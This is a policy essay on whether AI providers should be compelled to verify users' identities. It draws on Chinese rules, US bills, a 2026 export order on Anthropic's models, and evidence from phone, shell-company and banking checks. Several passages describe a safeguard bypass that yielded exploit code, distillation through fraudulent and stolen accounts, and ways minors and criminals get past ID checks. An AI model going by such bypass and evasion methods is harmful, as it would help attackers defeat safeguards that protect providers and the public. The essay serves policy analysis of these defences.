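On July 15, 2026, rules took effect for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins explain that users must register and provide information such as their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must call that contact if, for example, a user seems about to attempt suicide. It must also identify minors. It may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and it needs a parent's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. The rules exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

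These rules require information that a phone number doesn't provide. The registered subscriber may be an adult while the person chatting is a child, so a company that relied on phone numbers now needs another way to estimate age.

A Beijing Daily reporter tried several companion apps as the rules took effect (*“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧*, 2026). EVE and MoMood required real-name verification, and MoMood asked adults for a name, an ID card number and an emergency contact's phone number. Three mainstream apps, Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye, let new users start without real-name verification. When the reporter told a character on Maoxiang that they were 13, a warning appeared, but another user who got the same warning had closed it and carried on.

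Where apps did verify users, the check had some effect. One minor told the newspaper that after they chose "under 18," the characters they used to talk to disappeared and they couldn't change the setting back. But minors were also discussing on social media how to pass the check with a parent's ID card, and hoping that the apps wouldn't ask for a face scan. As Beijing Daily describes it, MoMood's form had no selfie step, so it would not catch a child who entered a parent's details. Zhang Shule, an industry commentator, told the paper that real-name checks make evasion slower and harder but that a few people will still get past them. The reporter tried only a handful of apps, around the first day of the new rules, so the test can't show how many minors the checks stopped.

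### Two drafts on cybercrime and cyberbullying

The Ministry of Public Security published a draft cybercrime law on January 31, 2026. It would forbid interfering with or undermining real-name registration systems, according to LexisNexis' *MPS Seeks Comments on the Law on the Prevention and Control* (2026). Caixin Global reported that violators could face fines or detention. The law had not been enacted as of mid-2026, according to NPC Observer's tracking page, *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*.

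A second draft, from July, covers cyberbullying, including abuse that uses AI. It would require platforms to verify users' identities before letting them post or send messages, according to GigaLaw's *China Releases Draft Law Targeting Cyberbullying, AI-Enabled Abuse*. The Cybersecurity Law already requires users of such services to provide their real identity information, so the draft would mainly strengthen an existing duty.

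### Fraud, speech and the trade in identities

The government presents real-name rules as a way to deny fraudsters phone numbers and bank accounts that can't be traced to them. The cybercrime draft targets the people who sell these. The online identity service's stated purposes include protecting citizens' identity information and supporting the digital economy. If websites store fewer people's ID card details, thieves have less to steal and resell.

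Critics argue that the same measures make it easier to control what people say. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) concludes that the cybercrime draft goes far beyond legitimate concerns about crime and significantly threatens human rights. Nie's *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (2026) warns that the draft would effectively end technical anonymity by extending real-name registration to network infrastructure and outlawing privacy tools because of what they can do, regardless of the user's intent.

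Article 10 of the deep synthesis provisions already requires providers to review both what users type and what the model produces, and to report illegal content to the authorities. Chinese law defines such content broadly enough to include inciting subversion and harming the nation's reputation. Some people with politically sensitive questions will probably decide not to ask them, because the provider reviews what they type, may have to report it, and can connect it to a phone number.

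Either effect is hard to measure. The Cybersecurity Law applied to the whole country at once, so there is no region without it to use for comparison. Fraud also changes with police campaigns and criminals' methods, so a drop after a new rule would not prove that the rule caused it. For speech, a researcher could compare what people wrote before and after they had to register, but would need to separate the effect of registration from that of censorship, which removes posts whether or not their authors are anonymous. The continuing supply of anonymous SIM cards is more direct evidence that people get around the rules, but it doesn't show how many do.

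### Models that need no account

Real-name registration applies to services, but people inside or outside China can download open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot without registering with the developer. A Chinese company that runs such a model only for its own staff falls outside the Interim Measures. If it uses the same model in a public chatbot, it has to verify its users.

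## What would make identity checks compulsory outside China?

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK appears to require a company to verify everyone who uses its model API. OpenAI and Anthropic check IDs voluntarily. Several bills in Congress address frontier AI and the theft of model capabilities, but they mostly regulate developers or punish attackers. The US government came closest to imposing a check in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone.

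### Laws that come close

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It doesn't require them to identify their users. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, mentions limiting API access to vetted users, but only as one example of a safety measure, so a developer could rely on filters instead. The UK's Online Safety Act makes some services check users' ages, but a person can often pass an age check without giving a name.

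The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares three US state measures on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the comparison came out. All three regulate developers, not their users. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the authorities. The New York and Illinois measures also require large developers to file information with a state agency about who owns them.

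These laws could still make a voluntary check binding. California requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a framework listed user vetting as a safeguard and the developer then let people skip it, the state could perhaps seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer could avoid this by changing the framework and publishing the change.

Sanctions give American providers another reason to know their customers. US companies must not deal with people and organizations on the Treasury's sanctions lists, and the sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A provider that serves a listed customer may be breaking the law, but the rules don't require it to collect passports from everyone else.

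### Bills that regulate developers

Smith's 2023 proposal for Microsoft is still the clearest one for making companies identify model users. For sensitive uses, it would require the company that deals with the customer to know who that customer is. The main bills before Congress in 2026 take a different approach.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with four colleagues in July. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to write, follow and prominently publish a risk framework. Each framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets risk thresholds, secures the model's weights and responds to incidents, but the bill's list of required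 topics does not include checking users' identities.

The bill could lead to identity checks indirectly. Licensed outside organizations would assess whether the largest developers were doing enough to reduce catastrophic risk, and an organization might decide that a developer was not doing enough if it didn't vet its users. Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes the Commerce Department's power to make rules under the bill as narrow. One of those rules would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and the department might try to include user vetting in those requirements.

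The bill's requirements are also very different from the banks' duty to report suspicious customers. Its "critical safety incidents" are the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A customer's suspicious questions about viruses would not count as any of these if they got no useful answer. LegiScan (2026), which tracks legislation, showed the bill in two House committees in September, with no action since its introduction. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

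Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan bill, according to Semafor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care doesn't specify any safeguard, but it could encourage identity checks, because a company accused of carelessly helping an attacker would want to show that it had checked who the attacker was.

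Senator Maria Cantwell published six principles for regulating frontier AI on October 7. Her plan includes mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). These measures concern the companies that build models. The plan is a set of principles for Congress, not a bill (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

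Age rules may be the more likely reason for ordinary users to face a compulsory check. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major US federal bills on chatbots. One of them, the GUARD Act, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages. A company that did this with ID cards would also learn its users' names, even though the law would only require it to check whether they were adults.

### Bills against model theft

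Two other bills deal with distillation by foreign companies. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized copying of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copying counts as an attack if it uses fraudulent credentials, breaks terms that forbid such training, or bypasses the owner's access controls, including "identity verification requirements."

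The bill therefore gives legal weight to identity checks that providers choose to run, but doesn't require them to run any. Its duties fall on federal agencies, which would investigate who carries out the attacks, publish a list of the attackers, and consider restricting exports to them. The president could also freeze the attackers' assets and forbid Americans to deal with them. American providers would then have to keep the sanctioned companies out, which would be hard without checking who was behind each account.

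The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to people in countries where the provider doesn't offer its models. It exempts services that only help people in those countries reach the open internet, such as some virtual private networks.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after an April 22 meeting, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A similar Senate bill, the BLADE Act, followed on August 5. The office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2026), one of its sponsors, says the act would expose foreign attackers, authorize sanctions and have the government work with companies to improve detection. Its announcement does not mention a duty to verify users.

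Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports H.R. 8283 but objects that it relies too heavily on terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and often forbid harmless things, so a researcher could break one without threatening national security. She would define the offense as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against anyone on the attackers list, because the accusations would probably come from AI companies and a mistake could badly damage an innocent firm.

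Even with a public list of attackers, no bill described here would require OpenAI to warn Anthropic after banning someone for trying to make malware. H.R. 8283 would allow but not require companies to report distillation attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department. The IAPS memo warns that antitrust and privacy law may discourage companies from sharing such information with each other, and it recommends that Congress have the government investigate these barriers.

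The table sorts the main measures by the duty they come closest to creating.

| Duty | Closest measure | Who would have to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify customers | Smith's 2023 proposal | The company that deals with the customer | A company's proposal |
| Screen for nationality | The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Lifted on June 30 |
| Keep records of use | Anthropic's rule that it retains Fable customers' data for 30 days | Anthropic | Company policy, announced by June |
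| Report suspicious use | Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity, made to get the June order lifted | Anthropic | A commitment by one company |
| Share names of bad actors | H.R. 8283 | Federal agencies, with voluntary help from companies | Approved by a House committee in April |

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

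The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyberweapon usable, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Stanford's Alex Stamos, who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

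On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring every foreign national from both models, including those in the US and Anthropic's own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time," so it shut both models down for all customers within hours. Its older models stayed available.

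The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a limited group of countries, including Russia and China, but it covered foreign nationals of every country, including US allies.

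It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to their home country. But a Claude user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, or that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology.

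Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible but noted that in January the House had passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access. That suggests lawmakers doubted existing law went far enough. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on June 23. If the government's theory is right, it needs only a letter, not a new law, to make any American provider screen users by nationality.

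The government first relaxed the order on June 26, when it let a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5. The letter didn't mention Fable, according to Fortune (2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports what Anthropic agreed to in return, and none of the conditions it lists required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The company agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the restrictions. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work.

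The order focused on users' citizenship, but the technical problem was a prompt that an American criminal could have used as easily as a foreign one. A foreign researcher who found another bypass might have reported it. The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem.

### What nationality screening would have needed

To keep Fable available to Americans, Anthropic would have needed to separate citizens and permanent residents from everyone else. The ID checks it had begun in April were not designed for this, because they accept driver's licenses, which foreigners living in the US on a visa can also get, as Gizmodo noted. A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans don't have one and would need a photo ID along with something like a birth certificate, which has no photograph. Permanent residents would need to show a green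 card.

A user's location also wouldn't show whether they were allowed to use Fable. The order allowed an American on vacation in Paris to use it, but not a French student in Boston. A provider that blocked foreign internet addresses would have shut out the American and let in the student.

Business customers would have been harder still. An American company could count as a US customer and have hundreds of foreign employees who were not allowed to use the model. The employer might already know their immigration status, but Anthropic would have had to rely on the employer to keep them out. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, warns that staff may also use a model without logging in to it. A company's sales software or coding tool might send their requests to Fable automatically. The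 company would have to find every such tool, then block foreign staff from it or switch it to another model.

If a California software firm used Fable to answer questions from visitors to its website, it would have to check each visitor's nationality before passing on a question, and Anthropic would need a way to confirm that it had done so. An AI agent that calls the model overnight has no nationality, so the provider would have to decide whether to check the person who started it, everyone who gives it instructions, or everyone who sees the results.

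Anthropic could not have built all this on a Friday evening. With several months' notice, it might have built a version for individual subscribers and large companies, but that version would probably have excluded many eligible people while their documents were checked or their employers set up controls.

### The rollout of GPT-5.6 Sol

The government took a more direct role in choosing customers when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model to about 20 partners. The government approved each one by name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI began releasing the model to the public on July 9, after the administration agreed to a broad launch (Quartz, 2026).

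An approved list is much easier to enforce than a ban on foreigners, because OpenAI didn't need to check passports to limit access to 20 known organizations. But such a list excludes nearly everyone, including Americans with good reasons to use the model. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including developers and businesses.

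The limited release followed an executive order that President Trump signed earlier in June. The order set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). But a developer that had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight had reason to agree to the government's requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme."

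In an August letter published by Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what public standards it uses to decide when a model is risky enough to justify limits on "foreign-national access, customer access, or continued deployment." They asked for an answer within 30 days.

### Arguments for a mandate

A law could stop providers from losing business when they check their users. Suppose two competing providers are deciding whether to introduce an ID check, which would reduce each one's losses from abuse but drive some customers away. The table uses invented figures to show how one provider's yearly profit would change.

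| | Its rival checks too | Its rival doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| It checks IDs | +$3 million | −$5 million |
| It doesn't check IDs | +$5 million | No change |

If both providers check identities, customers can't avoid the check by switching, and each provider gains $3 million. But whatever its rival does, each provider earns more by not checking, because it keeps its own customers and may attract the rival's. So neither checks, and neither gains anything. A law requiring both to check would solve this problem.

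OpenAI and Anthropic introduced identity checks without a law requiring them, but limited them to certain features and users, which may be as far as either was willing to go alone. A mandate would keep providers from losing customers over these checks only if it also covered the alternatives, including foreign services and downloadable models.

Legal certainty is another reason to prefer a statute. In June, Anthropic had no warning and no standard to meet. A law could specify which documents are acceptable, how long providers have to comply, and how rejected users can appeal. It could also protect a provider that checked carefully but was deceived, as the bank rules do by requiring a reasonable belief about a customer's identity. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," but this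 is an argument for a law on releasing models, and the company didn't ask for compulsory ID checks.

A federal law could also replace conflicting state rules. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a single national statute on frontier AI should override state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Differing state rules would make ID checks much harder, since a provider would have to work out where each user lived before it knew which documents to request.

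### Arguments against a mandate

Compulsory checks would cost small providers more per customer. If setting up and running a compliant system costs $1 million a year, a provider with 10 million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with 20,000 users pays $50. Large companies could absorb the cost and might welcome the requirement, because it would make it harder for new companies to compete with them.

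Congress could exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its revenue and spending thresholds. But people who want to avoid a check would then go to an exempt company, perhaps one that resells a large developer's model. If lawmakers covered resellers, they would again burden many small firms. They could reduce the problem by limiting the mandate to the most dangerous capabilities, which few small companies offer.

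Surveillance is a more basic objection. A provider that must identify every user has a record linking real names to private questions about subjects such as health, politics and legal trouble. The government could demand that record or tell the provider to exclude a new group. The June order shows that an instruction to exclude people can come without public debate. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch," according to Sobhan, and saw it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. If every provider already knew its users' nationalities, the government might be more willing to cut off foreigners, because it could do so without inconveniencing American voters.

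That last point is also an argument for checks. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so an order aimed at foreigners took Fable away from Americans too, including people defending computer networks. A working nationality check would have let those Americans keep access. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on whether the order was justified.

A mandate limited to high-risk capabilities would avoid much of the cost and most of the surveillance of a broader one. It would change little for OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers, because both companies already require more than an ID from people who want working exploits. It would mainly affect providers that offer similar capabilities with weaker checks.

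## Do identity checks stop abuse?

Supporters of compulsory checks assume that the checks reduce abuse. Most of the public evidence on this is indirect, coming from accounts of how offenders gained access to AI models and from older identity rules for phones, companies and banks.

### What good evidence would look like

The simplest test would compare abuse before and after a provider introduces a check. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 new accounts broke the rules in the month before the check and 30 did in the month after. The check might explain the drop, but so might a better filter or a cheaper rival that attracted the offenders.

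Comparing users with and without ID checks over the same period would be more convincing. A provider that had flagged 20,000 accounts could pick half at random, require those users to show an ID, and count the confirmed abuse in each half over the next three months. It would also have to record how many honest users gave up. Even this test would miss abuse that the provider didn't detect and offenders who moved to another company's model.

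Anthropic's published figures don't allow a comparison between users who had passed an ID check and those who had never faced one. Its total of 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 doesn't separate the two groups. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report Anthropic published in September, describes cases the company chose because they were notable or new. These cases show how some offenders work, but not how many offenders were turned away by an ID check.

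One pattern in the report does favor vetting. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which only approved users could reach. A Russian-speaking criminal operation failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, despite trying more than a dozen ways and attacking about 30 AI companies in four days. But Fable, which is open to the public and has strong filters, appeared in only one of the misuse cases, and it had been out for less than three months when the report's period ended. Filters and short exposure could therefore explain much of the pattern.

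### The distillation campaigns

The most detailed public numbers concern distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies used proxy services that resell access to Claude from large pools of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

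Anthropic responded in part by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. In April it began asking some users for ID. The campaigns continued, and Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
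| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic had given a different count for Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, reporting about 25,000 accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The two counts cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap.

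Anthropic's selective ID checks didn't end the campaigns. That doesn't prove ID checks are useless, because Anthropic checked only a small subset of users and nobody knows how large the campaigns would have been without the checks.

A check on every account would have affected some routes more than others. The proxy services would have needed a convincing document and a live face for each of the many accounts they opened with false identities and stolen payment cards. They also used API keys stolen from legitimate companies, whose owners could have passed any check. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, needed no account for part of its data because it bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax. An ownership check might have exposed the link, but only if someone had traced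 the owners instead of taking the shell company's word.

Identity checks also stop no one unless the provider has a rule about whom to refuse. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Serving these subsidiaries is legal, and both companies know who they are, but Anthropic's ownership rule excludes them.

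### How Anthropic found the offenders

Anthropic identified offenders mostly by their behavior. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in coordinated bursts and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers. Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax partly because the timing of its activity matched its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

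Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommend a similar approach in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Their three immediate recommendations are to detect suspicious behavior, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information between companies. One warning sign they list is a new account that immediately uses as much as its plan allows.

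When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from a barred country, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that don't pass. A failed check is much more informative when only flagged accounts are checked. The hypothetical check described earlier rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 2% of honest ones, and in that example only about 4% of the people rejected were malicious. Suppose instead that the provider checks only 1,000 flagged accounts, of which 200 are malicious. The check rejects 180 of those and 16 of the 800 honest users, so 92% of the people it rejects are malicious. The other 784 honest users can clear themselves by passing.

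In a biology case from May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for experiments that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application named a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in barred countries covert access to Claude. An ID check on the platform's operator would have produced one name, not the scientists' names. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic doesn't say whether those identities had passed an ID check.

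Knowing who the customer is might help catch abuse that monitoring misses. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April, these fake users talked to at least 25,000 real ones. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. A review of the studio's business might have raised questions, although the studio hid behind resellers and throwaway organizations.

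Two other cases involved researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic's filters mostly didn't block their requests, because the filters target known weapons that a novice could make, and the same research could lead to painkillers. Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably infer intent from such requests, and that providers need retained data and evidence about the account and the institution behind it.

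### What a check does to the price of an account

The main economic argument for checks is that they make accounts expensive to replace. An offender who needs thousands of accounts has to pay for each one and for a replacement after each ban.

Phone checks add very little to the price of a fake account in some countries. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what vendors charge to get a fake account past a text-message check on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. The comparison can't show how much each factor contributed, or whether the countries with higher prices had less abuse.

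No comparable index covers ID checks at AI companies in those figures, so the $50 in the last row below is an assumption.

| Check | Price per account | Cost of 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, at the UK price | $0.10 | $2,400 |
| Phone, at the US price | $0.26 | $6,240 |
| Phone, at the Japanese price | $4.93 | $118,320 |
| Verified identity | $50 | $1.2 million |

Whether $1.2 million is enough to deter abuse depends on what the accounts are worth to the buyer. A spammer who earns $10 from each $50 account before losing it would stop buying them. For the February distillation campaigns, $1.2 million comes to 7.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges, which a company training a frontier model could probably afford.

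The distiller could also buy fewer accounts and use each one more. Buying 2,400 accounts would cut the bill to $120,000, but each account would have to make about 6,700 exchanges instead of 670, which is easier to notice. Zhipu's operation was closer to this pattern, with roughly 2,800 exchanges per account in ten days.

The price of an account matters more when the provider detects abuse quickly. If a campaign needs *N* working accounts, and each costs *c* dollars and lasts *L* days, replacing them costs *N* × *c* / *L* dollars a day. For 3,500 accounts at $50 each, that is about $5,800 a day if an account lasts a month, and $35,000 if it lasts five days.

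Buying verified accounts in bulk could also push up their price. A vendor can use one SIM card to pass checks on hundreds of platforms, but if an AI provider lets each person verify only one account, as OpenAI does, 24,000 accounts require 24,000 people's identities. After a ban, that person's identity can't be used again with the same provider, though it might still work at another AI company.

None of this does much to stop an offender who needs only one account. Buying a verified account would cost them $50, and using their own ID would take a few minutes. Neither would deter someone planning a serious cyberattack or trying to make a pathogen, though they may be easier to find afterward and a ban would be harder to escape. So the price argument, though strong for spam and other bulk abuse, is weak for the rare, severe harms that worry providers most.

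### Phones, shell companies and banks

Governments have much longer experience with compulsory checks on phone users. About 160 require people to register prepaid SIM cards, according to the GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*. The paper reports no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. The GSMA represents phone operators, which must carry out the checks, and opposes making them compulsory. But some governments have reached similar conclusions. Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, according to the GSMA's *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013).

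The Philippines passed a SIM registration law in 2022. In 2024 the country still had about 6.2 million text scams and 600,000 victims, according to a senator's figures in GMA News' *Gatchalian opposes in-person appearance for SIM registration*. We can't tell from these figures whether registration helped, because there is no comparable count from before the law. Some scammers got around the law by using counterfeit cell sites. The regulator called the law an important tool but "not a silver bullet," according to Inquirer's *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams*.

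Offenders can also move across borders. The University of Cambridge notes that after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling verifications with Russian phone numbers by September 2025, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling verifications with other countries' numbers.

Two field experiments called Global Shell Games tested whether firms that set up shell companies carry out the required identity checks. Shell companies have no real business and can hide who owns money, so international standards require these firms to identify the true owner. Researchers posed as consultants, emailed the firms about forming a confidential company, and asked which identity documents they would need to provide. They randomly varied how risky the customer seemed. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the first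 round, with 7,146 approaches, and the second, with about 5,400.

| Result of the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm required authenticated photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm required photo ID without authentication | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Firm required no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied wanted no ID. A customer had to approach about 11 firms on average to find one that wanted no ID, and about 10 a decade later. If the replies were independent, someone who emailed 25 firms in the first round had a 90% chance of finding at least one. Findley and colleagues call the comparison between rounds tentative because the pool of firms had changed, but they found no sign that a decade of stricter rules had helped. Firms in rich OECD countries did worse than those in offshore centers, where a customer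 had to approach more than 25 firms.

The firms also paid little attention to risk. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* (Zimmerman) reports that, outside the US, they offered a company without requiring ID in 8.7% of approaches by a low-risk customer and 8.9% of approaches by a customer who worked in government procurement in a corrupt country. The share fell to 5.4% for a customer whose profile suggested terrorist financing. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies asking for accounts almost alike, perhaps because staff were following a routine.

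These experiments measured whether firms perform checks, not whether the checks reduce crime. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one central verification process, so a user can't look for a more lenient branch of the same company. API resellers look more like the shell company industry. Even if a law required all of them to verify users, an offender would need to find only one that didn't comply.

Official registers can also contain false information. Findley and colleagues found that the UK's company register, which required no proof from owners at the time, listed a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven." An AI provider that looked up a customer's owners there would have seen only what the company had entered.

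Estimates of what anti-money-laundering rules achieve are also low. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) finds that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). A later report, described in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, put seizures in the EU at 2.2% to 4.4% of organized crime's revenue. All these figures depend on guesses about how much criminals earn.

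These figures also cover only the money that authorities recover, so they leave out launderers who decide not to open an account because of a bank's questions. But Nazzari and Reuter found no evidence of deterrence in a broad review of the research, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). One reason they give is that the US and other wealthy countries never implemented critical parts of the system. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes the US system as expensive and apparently far from effective, but stresses that its effects are hard to measure.

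Unlike a bank, an AI provider can read a customer's request and refuse to answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the customer's identity to judge what they are doing. The banking record is therefore stronger evidence against paperwork alone than against identity checks combined with good monitoring.

### Which offenders a check would stop

Identity checks are most likely to deter opportunists, such as someone who decides on a whim to have a model write a scam email. Such a person probably has only their own ID, and many would leave or follow the rules if asked to show it. But the model's ordinary refusals also work best against these people, so the check may add little.

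AI has also made some lone offenders more capable. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. An ID check at sign-up would not have affected these attacks. According to Anthropic, they ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, and the hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

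Criminal groups buy or steal accounts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In such cases, the provider's records show the victim as the user. A Russian-speaking operation that sought an unreleased Claude model had used automation to create verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine ID checks and then took over the verified sessions. Stricter checks would raise these groups' costs and might drive out those with thin profits. They could also make stolen accounts more valuable, which would give criminals more reason to steal them from honest customers.

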